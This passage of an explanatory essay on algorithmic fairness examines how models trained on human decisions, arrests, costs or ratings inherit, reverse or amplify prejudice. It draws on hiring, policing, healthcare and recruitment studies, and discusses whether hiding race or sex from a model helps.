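On their own, human screeners chose about 50% of the 800 candidates for interview. The automatic interviews added another 30%, whom the algorithm selected and the screeners would have rejected. The rest withdrew. Of the added candidates, 37% passed the interviews and got an offer. They were 14% more likely to do so than candidates chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners, and 18% more likely to accept the offer. Once hired, they also added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day, a crude measure of productivity.

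Cowgill reports that the gains came from less traditional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. This is the best evidence so far that a model trained on a compound label can be less biased than the people who produced the data. But in the 2020 draft, the sections on differences between candidates and the role of noise have headings but no text. The draft therefore shows that the algorithm found good candidates the screeners had missed, but it is much less clear whether noisy screening was the reason.

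The experiment also only added interviews and took none away because of low scores, so it provides less evidence about applicants whom the screeners would have interviewed but the algorithm would have rejected. A company that let the algorithm make all the decisions would be relying on those rejections too.

Another result does fit Cowgill's assumption that the screeners' private impressions were mostly noise. Screeners rated the algorithm's candidates from 1 to 5, and the ratings helped predict who would pass, but they added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's score. This comparison covers only candidates who had scored well, so screeners could still have useful insights about the other 39,000.

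Cowgill also warns against judging an algorithm by its weights. Suppose a model gives inexperienced applicants lower scores but still selects 20% of them for interview. The model penalizes them relative to experienced applicants, but if the recruiter had been interviewing only 10% of inexperienced applicants, they are better off with the model.

### Models of judges

Psychologists were comparing people with models of those people half a century before Cowgill. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) worked out the conditions under which a mathematical model of a clinician's judgements would predict more accurately than the clinician. Goldberg then checked these conditions against the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients from the results of a personality test.

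Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguishes two kinds of linear model. An "actuarial" model predicts what actually happened, so it uses an outcome label. A "bootstrapping" model predicts the judge's prediction, so it uses a decision label. Dawes writes that researchers had found both kinds superior to human judges. It is odd that a bootstrapping model can outperform the judge, since it learns only from that judge's predictions.

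The model can predict the outcome better than the judge because it drops the judge's inconsistency. A judge's rating is the sum of the part that a fitted linear model reproduces and a remainder. If the remainder is unrelated to the outcome, it only adds noise, and the judge's correlation with the outcome equals the model's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the model's correlation with the judge. For example, if the model correlates 0.8 with the judge and 0.35 with the outcome, the judge's ratings correlate only 0.28 with the outcome. The judge can still predict better than the model if the remainder contains enough information about the outcome.

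The formula reproduces a consistent prejudice. Suppose a judge rates applicants on merit, subtracts 5 points from anyone in the disadvantaged group, and adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The formula keeps the 5-point penalty but removes the random error. If two applicants are equally good, the judge rates the disadvantaged one higher 36% of the time, and the formula never does. If the disadvantaged applicant is 6 points better, the judge ranks the two correctly 53% of the time, and the formula always does. Removing the random error therefore makes the same penalty more harmful to some applicants and less harmful to others.

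A model of a judge can beat the judge even if the judge's weights aren't especially good. Dawes reported that linear models with randomly chosen weights also did better than real judges, as long as each predictor was weighted in the right direction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* also discusses using equal weights to decide which bullet the Denver police should use. If almost any sensible weights will do, an employer can get the benefit of consistency without copying a recruiter, and can leave out the recruiter's penalty. In Cowgill's experiment, a simple linear formula with a few variables recovered 70–90% of the productivity gain, although Cowgill thinks it would have been hard to find the right weights without building the larger model first.

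### A network that amplified a slight bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured this kind of amplification in a task with a known right answer. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad. The same network was 96% accurate when trained on the correct answers, so its design did not cause the bias.

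Glickman and Sharot then varied the noise in the labels. When they took the correct answers and switched 3% of them towards "sad", the network's bias was also 3 percentage points. When they used random labels of which 53% were "sad", the network classified every set of faces as "sad". The cutoff effect alone explains the second result. If the faces give no clue to the label, the best estimate for every set is a 53% chance of "sad", which is above one half. A network that output this probability instead of a label would not have exaggerated the bias.

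Noise makes the bias worse in Glickman and Sharot's study but can correct it in Cowgill's model, because the two use different training labels. Glickman and Sharot trained on people's judgements alone, so noise hid the facts and left the bias as the most predictable pattern in the data. In Cowgill's model, noise gives better candidates a chance to pass an interview, and the compound label records that they passed. A firm with noisy recruiters should therefore expect very different results from training on invitations than from training on offers.

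### Passing the bias back

The next part of Glickman and Sharot's experiment tested whether the network would affect new people. Participants first judged the faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more trials, in which they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. The share of "more sad" among their initial answers rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% by the last block. They had learned the network's bias and were applying it before they saw its answer.

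This did not happen when people saw other people's answers, which were less biased and which participants paid less attention to. Participants changed their answer 11% of the time when a human disagreed with them, compared with 33% when the network did. When the researchers labelled human answers as an AI's, the 11% rose to 32%. In a separate task with moving dots, people said an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had shifted their judgements equally. Accurate advice improved people's judgement, so the loop can spread accuracy as well as error.

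Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments looked at a bias closer to racial prejudice than a tilt towards seeing sadness. They asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these images and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group who looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts.

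In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied the same influence in hiring. They had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations in 1,526 scenarios, choosing three of five candidates in each. The candidates were men with comparable work histories, whose names and club memberships signalled their race. Without recommendations, or with recommendations that treated the groups equally, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time, whether the recommendations matched common racial stereotypes or went against them.

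Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%, but participants' scores did not predict their choices. The study may overstate how readily recruiters would follow recommendations in real hiring, because the candidates were comparable, which made the recommendation an easy way to break a tie, and participants had no stake in who got the job. But Cowgill's professional screeners also deferred to the algorithm, agreeing with 60% of its choices when they did not know about them and 85% when they did.

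If the company later trains a new model on these decisions, the training labels will partly reflect the old model's preferences. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose evenly without the software, so an analyst who saw only their assisted decisions might attribute the software's bias to them.

Cowgill's two-candidate example shows how such a loop could make a bias harder to remove. Suppose recruiters follow the model's choice half the time and decide for themselves the other half, when they pick the better candidate with probability q. If q is 0.4, a compound model picks the better candidate, and the share of better candidates in the new data rises to 0.7. If q is 0.3, the model picks the favoured candidate, and the share drops to 0.15. A difference of 0.1 between two groups of recruiters becomes a difference of 0.55 in the new data.

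Suppose the second firm trains its recruiters to be less prejudiced, and their own q rises from 0.3 to 0.4. A new model trained only on their own judgments would then choose the better candidate. But the recruiters still follow the old model half the time, so they choose the better candidate in only 20% of the pairs in the new data, and a retrained model makes the same choice as before. Retraining would change the model's choice only if the recruiters' own q exceeded 2/3.

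## Does hiding race or sex from the model prevent it?

Leaving race or sex out of a model's inputs usually reduces the prejudice it learns from the human decisions it is trained on, but rarely removes all of it, because other inputs can reveal them. The program at St George's inferred race from surnames and birthplaces, and other words on a CV could stand in for the ones that Amazon's engineers blocked.

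*On the Direction of Discrimination* (2018) gives two conditions under which an omitted trait still affects a model's predictions: the trait has to help predict the label, and the remaining features have to allow a rough guess at the trait. When the label is a prejudiced person's decision, the prejudice makes the trait predictive, so whether the trait still affects the predictions depends on whether the remaining features allow that guess.

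### An average over groups

A blind model gives everyone with the same record the same score. Let w be the share of people with record x who belong to the disadvantaged group. The score is then

w × P(S = 1 | x, R = 1) + (1 − w) × P(S = 1 | x, R = 0).

In the policing example with τ = 0.1, the officer searches 50% of Black pedestrians with record x and 25% of white pedestrians with the same record. The blind score is 0.45 if 80% of the people with that record are Black, and 0.30 if 20% are.

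Prejudice (τ) does not change w, so the blind score for a record still rises or stays the same as τ rises. But any increase now also applies to white pedestrians with the same record.

If each record belongs to only one group, w is always 0 or 1, and the blind model gives the same scores as a model that sees race. Rambachan and Roth call group membership "reconstructable" in this case, and the model inherits all of the prejudice. If both groups have the same mix of records, prejudice raises their average scores equally, so the model's average scores are the same for both groups.

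### Who bears the prejudice

Between these extremes, hiding race can make the gap move in the opposite direction. Rambachan and Roth show this using a single feature with two values, one typical of each group. Their example uses outcome labels, but they say the same intuition holds for decision labels.

Suppose the feature is the precinct. Police stop 1,000 Black pedestrians, 900 of them in the south, and 1,000 white pedestrians, 900 of them in the north. Prejudice leads the officers to search 50 extra Black pedestrians and no extra white pedestrians. The table shows how much each group's average score rises.

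| Location of the 50 extra searches | Model | Black average | White average |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | Sees race | +0.050 | 0 |
| South | Blind | +0.045 | +0.005 |
| North | Sees race | +0.050 | 0 |
| North | Blind | +0.005 | +0.045 |

If the extra searches are in the north, the blind model raises the score of each of the 1,000 people stopped there by 0.05. Because 900 of them are white, the gap moves against white pedestrians, even though every extra search was of a Black pedestrian.

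Where the extra searches happen depends on where the marginal cases are. The south would have few marginal cases if the officers already thought nearly all Black pedestrians there were either clearly suspicious or clearly harmless.

In both versions, the blind model passes on less of the prejudice to Black pedestrians than the model that sees race. This is true in general for decision labels, because the blind model spreads the extra searches for each record over everyone who has that record. Most of the reduction goes to Black pedestrians whose records are common among white people, and very little goes to those whose records are typical of their own group.

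### How a penalty moves to a proxy

In the earlier example, a judge rates applicants on merit and subtracts 5 points from every woman. Half the applicants are women, and on average they are as good as the men. The developer trains a model on the ratings and hides the applicants' sex from it, but the CVs include a yes-or-no feature that is more common among women and is unrelated to merit.

If the feature's correlation with sex is 0.8, 90% of women and 10% of men have it. People with the feature lost 4.5 points on average and people without it lost 0.5, so the model learns to subtract 4 points from anyone with the feature. Women then score 3.2 points lower than men on average.

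| Correlation with sex | Points the model subtracts for the proxy | Remaining gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.20 |

When race or sex is hidden from the model, the weight on a proxy equals the original penalty times the proxy's correlation with the hidden trait. The remaining gap equals the penalty times the square of that correlation. A proxy with a correlation of 0.2 therefore preserves 4% of the gap, while one with a correlation of 0.8 preserves 64%.

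### The Grenoble simulation

Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, tested anonymisation on simulated job applications. Each recruitment had five candidates, each with five job-related features, five protected traits and five proxies. Each proxy matched one trait, with which it had a correlation of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. In the discrimination scenario, the recruiter set aside candidates whose protected traits fell below a threshold and ranked the others on merit. Depending on the threshold, this excluded about 3% to 97% of candidates. In the self-censorship scenario, stereotypes made some candidates perform worse on the job-related measures.

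For each setting, the team generated 100 datasets of 5,000 recruitments and trained five standard algorithms to predict a decision label, who got the job. They then checked how often each algorithm picked the best candidate on merit in 500 new recruitments. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Algorithms trained on fair decisions were right about 97% of the time, but biased training data reduced this to about 55% in the worst cases. More complex methods, such as a small neural network, did no better than logistic regression. Mildly biased data sometimes improved the predictions of only one method, nearest neighbours, which scores a candidate by the results of the most similar past candidates. But that method was also the least accurate on fair data.

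Removing the protected traits improved accuracy by about 25% when the proxies were weak and the bias was at its strongest. When the proxies had a correlation of 0.8 with the protected traits, removing them made almost no difference, however biased the data were.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the weights that logistic regression learned. When the model had access to the protected traits, it used them and gave the proxies little weight, but when the traits were removed, the weight moved to the proxies. With weak proxies and little bias, each proxy had a statistically significant weight in just over half of the simulations. With stronger proxies or more bias, it nearly always did. The weights on the proxies were smaller than those on the traits they replaced, as in the table above.

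These weights are hard to interpret because they come from the self-censorship scenario. As the paper describes it, the hiring decision there depends only on the lowered job-related measures, which are also inputs to the algorithm, so the protected traits should have had almost no weight to pass on to proxies. Theory predicts the shift towards proxies, but the sizes of the weights are not good evidence about discrimination by recruiters.

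Anonymising removes more of the gap when proxies are only weakly correlated with the hidden trait. Wang and colleagues describe a correlation of 0.2 as fairly common in organisational psychology and 0.8 as very rare. But each trait in their simulation had only one proxy, and a CV can contain dozens. Suppose the judge's applicants have 20 features that each correlate 0.2 with sex and are otherwise unrelated to one another. A linear model using all 20 would keep about 45% of the gap, compared with 4% for a model using only one.

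### CVs with deliberately biased scores

Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, tested proxies that are less obvious than a line on a CV. They created 24,000 synthetic CVs and scored them with a formula based on a recruitment expert's advice, then made a biased set by lowering the women's scores. They trained neural networks on 19,200 of the CVs and had each network choose the top 100 of the other 4,800.

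| Training scores | Inputs besides merits | Men in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Gender and ethnicity | 51 |
| Biased | Gender and ethnicity | 87 |
| Biased | None | 50 |
| Biased | Features from a face photo | 77 |

Hiding gender worked perfectly in the third row because the merits had been generated without regard to gender, so the network had no proxy to use. In few real CVs are the merits so unrelated to gender. In the last row, the photo features restored most of the bias, even though they came from a network trained to recognise faces, not gender.

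The network without photos was also the worst at matching the biased scores, so a developer who judged models by how well they matched those scores would have added the photos.

A later study, *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025), used short biographies instead of photos. It passed the biographies through two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and trained a scoring tool on the output and the applicants' merits. Gender was not an input. After training on biased scores, the tool's shortlists of 500 were 69% male with BERT and 67% male with RoBERTa. They also missed more good candidates than shortlists produced after training on fair scores. With BERT, the shortlist included 71% of the 500 best applicants, compared with 78% after fair training.

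The team then looked for words that had a large effect on the scores and were linked to gender. Some were obvious, such as "husband", while others, such as "children" and "family", reflected stereotypes. Masking these words and the applicants' names made the shortlists almost evenly split by gender, and the share of the best applicants on the BERT shortlist rose to 75%.

Another method penalised the tool during training if a second network could work out gender from its internal features. The resulting shortlists were about 54% male, but with BERT they included 83% of the best applicants, more than the tool trained on fair scores found. Training on biased labels should not be better than training on fair ones for finding the best applicants, so differences of a few points probably reflect the details of training more than the methods.

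Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, repeated the exercise with nine language models. A classifier identified gender at least 97% of the time from the original biographies, and 75–80% of the time from biographies without names, pronouns and titles. The lower accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between predicted and actual gender, so removing those words could still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the gap caused by a constant penalty.

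Models trained on biased scores put 19 to 25 women in the top 100 when they used the original biographies. With the edited biographies, the split between men and women was never more uneven than 60 to 40. The models had also been selected partly for giving men and women similar scores, so a developer who only edited the text might see a larger gap.

All of these CVs are synthetic, and the researchers chose the penalty. The studies show that models can find proxies in photos and prose, but they don't measure how strong those proxies are in a real employer's files.

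### When an extra feature makes the model worse

Developers often include every feature they have, on the theory that a useless one will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can fail when the label differs systematically from what the user cares about. Adding a feature changes the model's squared error on the true outcome by

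V − 2C,

where V is how much the feature moves the scores of people who were otherwise alike (their variance), and C is how far those movements go along with the true outcome (their covariance). V is never negative. If the feature moves scores in the wrong direction, or in a direction unrelated to the truth, the model gets worse.

In the judge example, sex is unrelated to merit. Adding sex to a model that sees only merit moves every score up or down by 2.5 points, so V is 6.25 and C is 0. Adding the strong proxy instead moves scores by 2 points, so V is 4. Both additions make the model better at predicting the judge's ratings and worse at predicting merit.

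Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 50 of 100 people commit an offence every year and the others never do. Police arrest 40% of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. The people not arrested this year number 80 in the first neighbourhood, including 30 offenders, and 90 in the second, including 40 offenders. Of these people, those in the first neighbourhood are less likely to offend next year (38% against 44%) but more likely to be arrested (15% against 9%). A model that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrests will therefore wrongly rank them as more likely to offend.

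Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested whether leaving out location improves predictions, using 25,918 felony arrests in an American county. Nobody can observe all crime, so they simulated the true offences under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location improved the predictions when they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend. Including it was better when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. We cannot tell from the data which assumption is right.

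The second case includes a measure of the true outcome, which is how ill patients are. Hospitals instead use predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care. On a synthetic version of real patient records, a model that used only 128 measures of current health found more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases than a model that also used demographics and past costs. The health-only model also enrolled more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

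This supports hiding race or sex when the label is a prejudiced decision and the trait has no bearing on the true outcome. It does not mean developers should remove every proxy. Years of experience may differ between men and women and still predict job performance, so a model without this information could be worse for everyone.

### The case for letting the model see

Some researchers argue that hiding race or sex from the model is a mistake because it makes the prejudice harder to remove. Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, give the example of clerks who set interest rates on loans. A fair clerk uses only the applicant's salary, while a discriminating clerk adds an amount that depends on race. If a developer drops race from the data, the model may add that amount based on the applicant's postcode instead.

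One proposal is to train the model with the trait included and then average its predictions over the trait's values. In the judge example, a model given sex as an input learns to subtract 5 points for being a woman and nothing for the proxy. Averaging over the two sexes subtracts 2.5 points from everybody, which removes the gap, whereas the blind model with the strong proxy left a gap of 3.2 points.

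The finished score does not depend on the applicant's own sex, which matters because the law often forbids employers and lenders to use such traits in their decisions. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines a proxy as something that is correlated with a protected group and causally influences the system's output. After the averaging, the feature in this example is still correlated with sex but no longer influences the score.

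Grabowicz and colleagues prove their result for discrimination that adds the same amount regardless of the rest of the record. An officer with a lower bar for Black pedestrians does not meet this condition, because the effect on searches depends on how many people are near the bar. In the precinct example with the extra searches in the north, a model that sees race raises the score of the 100 Black pedestrians there by 0.5. A simple average over the two races would raise the score of all 1,000 people stopped there by 0.25. If the police searched people at the rate of their scores, this would produce 250 extra searches, compared with 50 under the blind model.

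Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting an algorithm use race may sometimes reduce discrimination. When the algorithm is trained on past human decisions, this depends on someone correcting for the discrimination in them. Without that correction, a model that uses race inherits all of the discrimination, which is worse for the disadvantaged group than a model that doesn't use race.

Most repairs to "blind" models also use race or sex during development, so the disagreement is narrower than it first seems. Peña and colleagues needed each applicant's recorded gender to find the gendered words and to train the second network. An employer that keeps no record of applicants' sex or race can't do either, and would struggle to tell whether its blind model produces a gap between groups.

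## What if the outcome is itself someone's judgement?

An outcome label can contain prejudice, because many recorded outcomes are decisions too. A new arrest is a police officer's decision, a performance rating is a manager's, and a passed interview is a panel's. The algorithm in Cowgill's experiment learned from job offers, which depended on what the company's employees thought of the candidates they interviewed. *Hiring as Exploration* counts an interviewed applicant as a success if the firm hired them. Rambachan and Roth set this problem aside when they prove bias reversal, but acknowledge it is often a significant concern in real data.

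### A penalty in the record

Suppose a manager rates the people whom a recruiter hired, and gives members of the disadvantaged group lower ratings than their work deserves. If δ is the size of this penalty, the record contains Y − δR instead of Y. For a yes-or-no outcome, δ is the share of the group's hires who did well but whom the manager recorded as failures. A model trained on the people hired then learns this score for the disadvantaged group:

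score = E[p | p ≥ c + τ, X = x, R = 1] − δ.

The recruiter's prejudice (τ) raises the first term, which is bias reversal, and the manager's prejudice lowers the score by δ.

In the hiring example, the chances of doing well among applicants with a certain record are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, and the hiring bar without prejudice is 0.6. The first term is then 0.75 + τ/2, and the other group's score is 0.75.

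| Recruiter's prejudice (τ) | Manager's penalty (δ) | Group's hires who did well | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

When τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the reversal effect is larger than the inheritance effect, so the model favours the disadvantaged group. If δ rises to 0.10 and τ stays the same, inheritance is the larger effect. In the last row the two effects cancel, and both groups get the same score even though the recruiter and the manager are both prejudiced.

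The recruiter demanded more of the disadvantaged group, but the third row would mislead anyone who audited the recruiter into thinking the opposite. The files show that 70% of the group's hires succeeded, compared with 75% of the others, which makes the recruiter look too lenient with the group.

If the recruiter and the manager share the same attitudes, δ probably grows with τ. For an even spread, a bell curve and many other common distributions, raising the bar by 0.1 raises the average of those who clear it by at most 0.1. A manager whose penalty is at least as large as the recruiter's therefore cancels or outweighs the reversal.

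A manager's prejudice can also change whom an unprejudiced recruiter hires. If the firm pays the recruiter according to the manager's ratings, the recruiter has a reason to hire someone from the disadvantaged group only if p − δ ≥ c. With δ = 0.1, the bar for the group rises to 0.7, and the model learns a score of 0.70. The data are the same as in the third row, so nobody could tell from them whether the recruiter was prejudiced or was responding to the manager.

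Cowgill considers a proportional penalty, in which each success by the better candidate counts for only 90% of its value. In the earlier two-candidate example, a compound model would then correct the recruiter only if the recruiter picked the better candidate more than about 36% of the time, up from a third. The better candidate is twice as likely to pass, so if each of their successes counted for less than half its value, they would look like the worse candidate. No amount of noise could then correct the recruiter's bias, because noise alone never makes a biased recruiter pick the better candidate more than half the time.

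### When arrest stands in for crime

Courts use risk assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers train these tools on whether the police arrested past defendants again. The New York bail data discussed earlier also count a new arrest as misconduct.

The error in this label probably works against Black defendants in drug and traffic cases. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle, where the police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested a higher proportion of the Black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did. Researchers have often treated arrests for violent crime as a safer measure, partly because officers have less discretion over them.

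In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this on police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The records include the offender's reported race even when police arrested nobody, so they provide a measure of offending that doesn't depend on the decision to arrest. Overall, 56% of incidents with a white offender led to an arrest, compared with 42% of those with a Black offender.

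| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

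As in the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, a tool trained on these arrests would rate people in Nashville as riskier than people in Memphis who offend equally often. Even without the city as an input, it would give lower scores to people whose features are more common in Memphis. Since more of the offenders there are Black, this error would tend to favour Black defendants.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rate for Black offenders, and neither is leniency. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, and residents who distrust the police, partly because of over-policing, may cooperate less with investigations. Most violent crime in the data was between people of the same race, so a low arrest rate for Black offenders usually also means a low arrest rate for crimes against Black victims. If the first explanation is right, the low risk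 scores would result from police neglecting those victims.

A developer can't fix the label by adding back a constant δ. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the link between the offender's race and arrest changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which crimes they included. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but seemed less likely to be arrested for rapes and simple assaults against Black victims.

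The correction would also have to account for how often people offend, which these records don't show because they don't identify offenders. Someone who commits one assault has a 26% chance of arrest in Memphis and 54% in Nashville. If every assault carried the same independent risk of arrest, someone who committed ten would have a 95% chance of at least one arrest in Memphis and nearly 100% in Nashville. The label would then be much less accurate for occasional offenders than for frequent ones.

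The records are also incomplete. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. Some agencies may leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high.

### Speeding tickets and recorded speed

Speeding is one of the few offences that researchers can measure without relying on the police. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) uses the location and speed of 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida, recorded by their phones every ten seconds. The researchers matched these data to the state's records of speeding tickets. Racial and ethnic minority drivers were 24–33% more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than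 white counterparts* (2025), the groups did not differ noticeably in how much they sped, and minority drivers' fines were 34% higher.

These data include everyone's speed, whether or not an officer stopped them, so selective labels can't produce a reversal, and a model trained to predict tickets would inherit the prejudice in them directly. If a white driver has a 3% chance of a ticket in a given year, a minority driver with the same habits has a 3.7–4.0% chance, and the model would learn that difference as a difference in risk. Car insurers typically charge more after a ticket, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. An insurer that trained its model on recorded speed instead of tickets would avoid this problem.

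The finding may not apply to other states or to people who don't drive for Lyft. It also doesn't contradict the results on violent crime. An officer usually decides whom to stop for speeding, whereas an assault investigation often depends on a victim who reports the crime and helps identify the offender.

### Predicting costs instead of illness

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured outcomes can reproduce racial bias on a large scale, and that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds. Their examples come from health care, where hospitals use predicted costs to choose patients for extra care. In *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan describes one such algorithm, which was applied to more than 100 million people.

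The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had worse access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients. Among patients who only just qualified for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 28% more chronic illnesses. Mullainathan simulated replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of enrolled patients from 17.7% to 36.1%. (The abstract of the published study gives 46.5%.)

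A patient's cost results from many decisions by doctors, insurers and patients. Here, δ corresponds to the care that Black patients needed but did not get.

This bias is hard to detect because a model trained on a prejudiced manager's ratings looks accurate when tested against those ratings, just as a cost model does when tested against costs.

Standard fairness corrections can make matters worse for the same reason. One of them, equalized odds, requires a model to have the same error rates in every group. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* (Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, 2021) shows that it may increase discrimination when the outcome is mismeasured. Suppose an employer's model selects 60 of the 100 good workers in each of two groups. The manager recorded all the good workers in the first group correctly but recorded 20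 in the second group as poor, and the model rejects all 20. By the manager's records, the model selects 60 of 100 good workers in the first group and 60 of 80 in the second, so it seems to favour the second group. If the developer raises the second group's cutoff until the model selects 60% of its recorded good workers, the model will select only 48 of the 100 who are actually good.

Basu and colleagues also conclude that algorithmic discrimination would disappear if there were no selection into the data. That conclusion does not seem to hold for a penalty aimed at one group. The speeding data include drivers whom the police never stopped, but a model that predicts tickets would still overestimate the risk of minority drivers.

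In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups. If the label is wrong, looking for another label is usually better than adjusting the model's error rates.

### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

In Mullainathan's second story, researchers did find a better label. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something inside it that the grades don't reflect.

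Mullainathan, Obermeyer and three colleagues tested these explanations in 2021. They trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient had reported. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients to train and develop the network, then tested it on another 1,295 patients.

In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from radiologists, so the grades explained 9% of it. The gap was 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the network, so the network explained 43%. The network also explained more of the gaps by income (32%, versus 16% for the grades) and education (30% versus 8%).

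The network predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, so it was not just recognising race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers also retrained it without any Black patients, so that it could not learn to associate being Black with pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grades on average, so including Black patients in the training data helped too.

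Everyone in the study had X-rays and reported their pain, so the result does not depend on a doctor's choice of whom to examine. A network trained to copy the radiologists' grades would presumably have missed the same features of the knee that the grades leave out. Even a fair-minded radiologist will produce biased labels when using a scale that fits one population badly.

Reported pain is also a judgement, but it is the patient's own, and relieving pain is a large part of what treatment is for. Pain is still hard to predict from an X-ray, and the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades. But in a simulation that used the network's score instead of the grade to decide who might be eligible for knee surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that were eligible rose from 11% to 22%.

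### Candidates' replies at Jobindex

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. In 2023 the company added a recommender that suggests 100 candidates for each job. It learned from the positive or negative feedback that contacted candidates had given about the jobs. The label is therefore the candidate's judgement rather than the recruiter's, but recruiters still determine who is in the sample by choosing whom to contact.

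Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers examined 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 in *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (2026). For each job, they compared the list of candidates the recruiter had contacted with a list of the same number of the recommender's top candidates. They divided the share of available women who were on a list by the share of available men who were on it, so a ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being on it.

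| List of candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender's top candidates | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.85 |
| – from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| – from their own later searches | 0.88 |

The recommender's lists were less balanced than the recruiters' own, so taking the recruiter's decision out of the label did not make the system neutral. The result also differs from what we would expect from bias reversal if recruiters had held women to a higher standard, because the women they contacted might then have replied more positively than the men.

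Kaya and Bogers suspect that the recommender learned old biases from the period before September 2021, when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photos in the search results. That explanation fits a model trained on recruiters' choices better than one trained on candidates' replies, as this one was. Women may instead have replied positively less often than men to the jobs recruiters offered them. A reply shows whether someone is interested in a job, not whether they would be good at it. Kaya and Bogers did not compare the recommender with one trained on recruiters' choices, so we can't tell from their study whether training on those choices would have produced better or worse lists.

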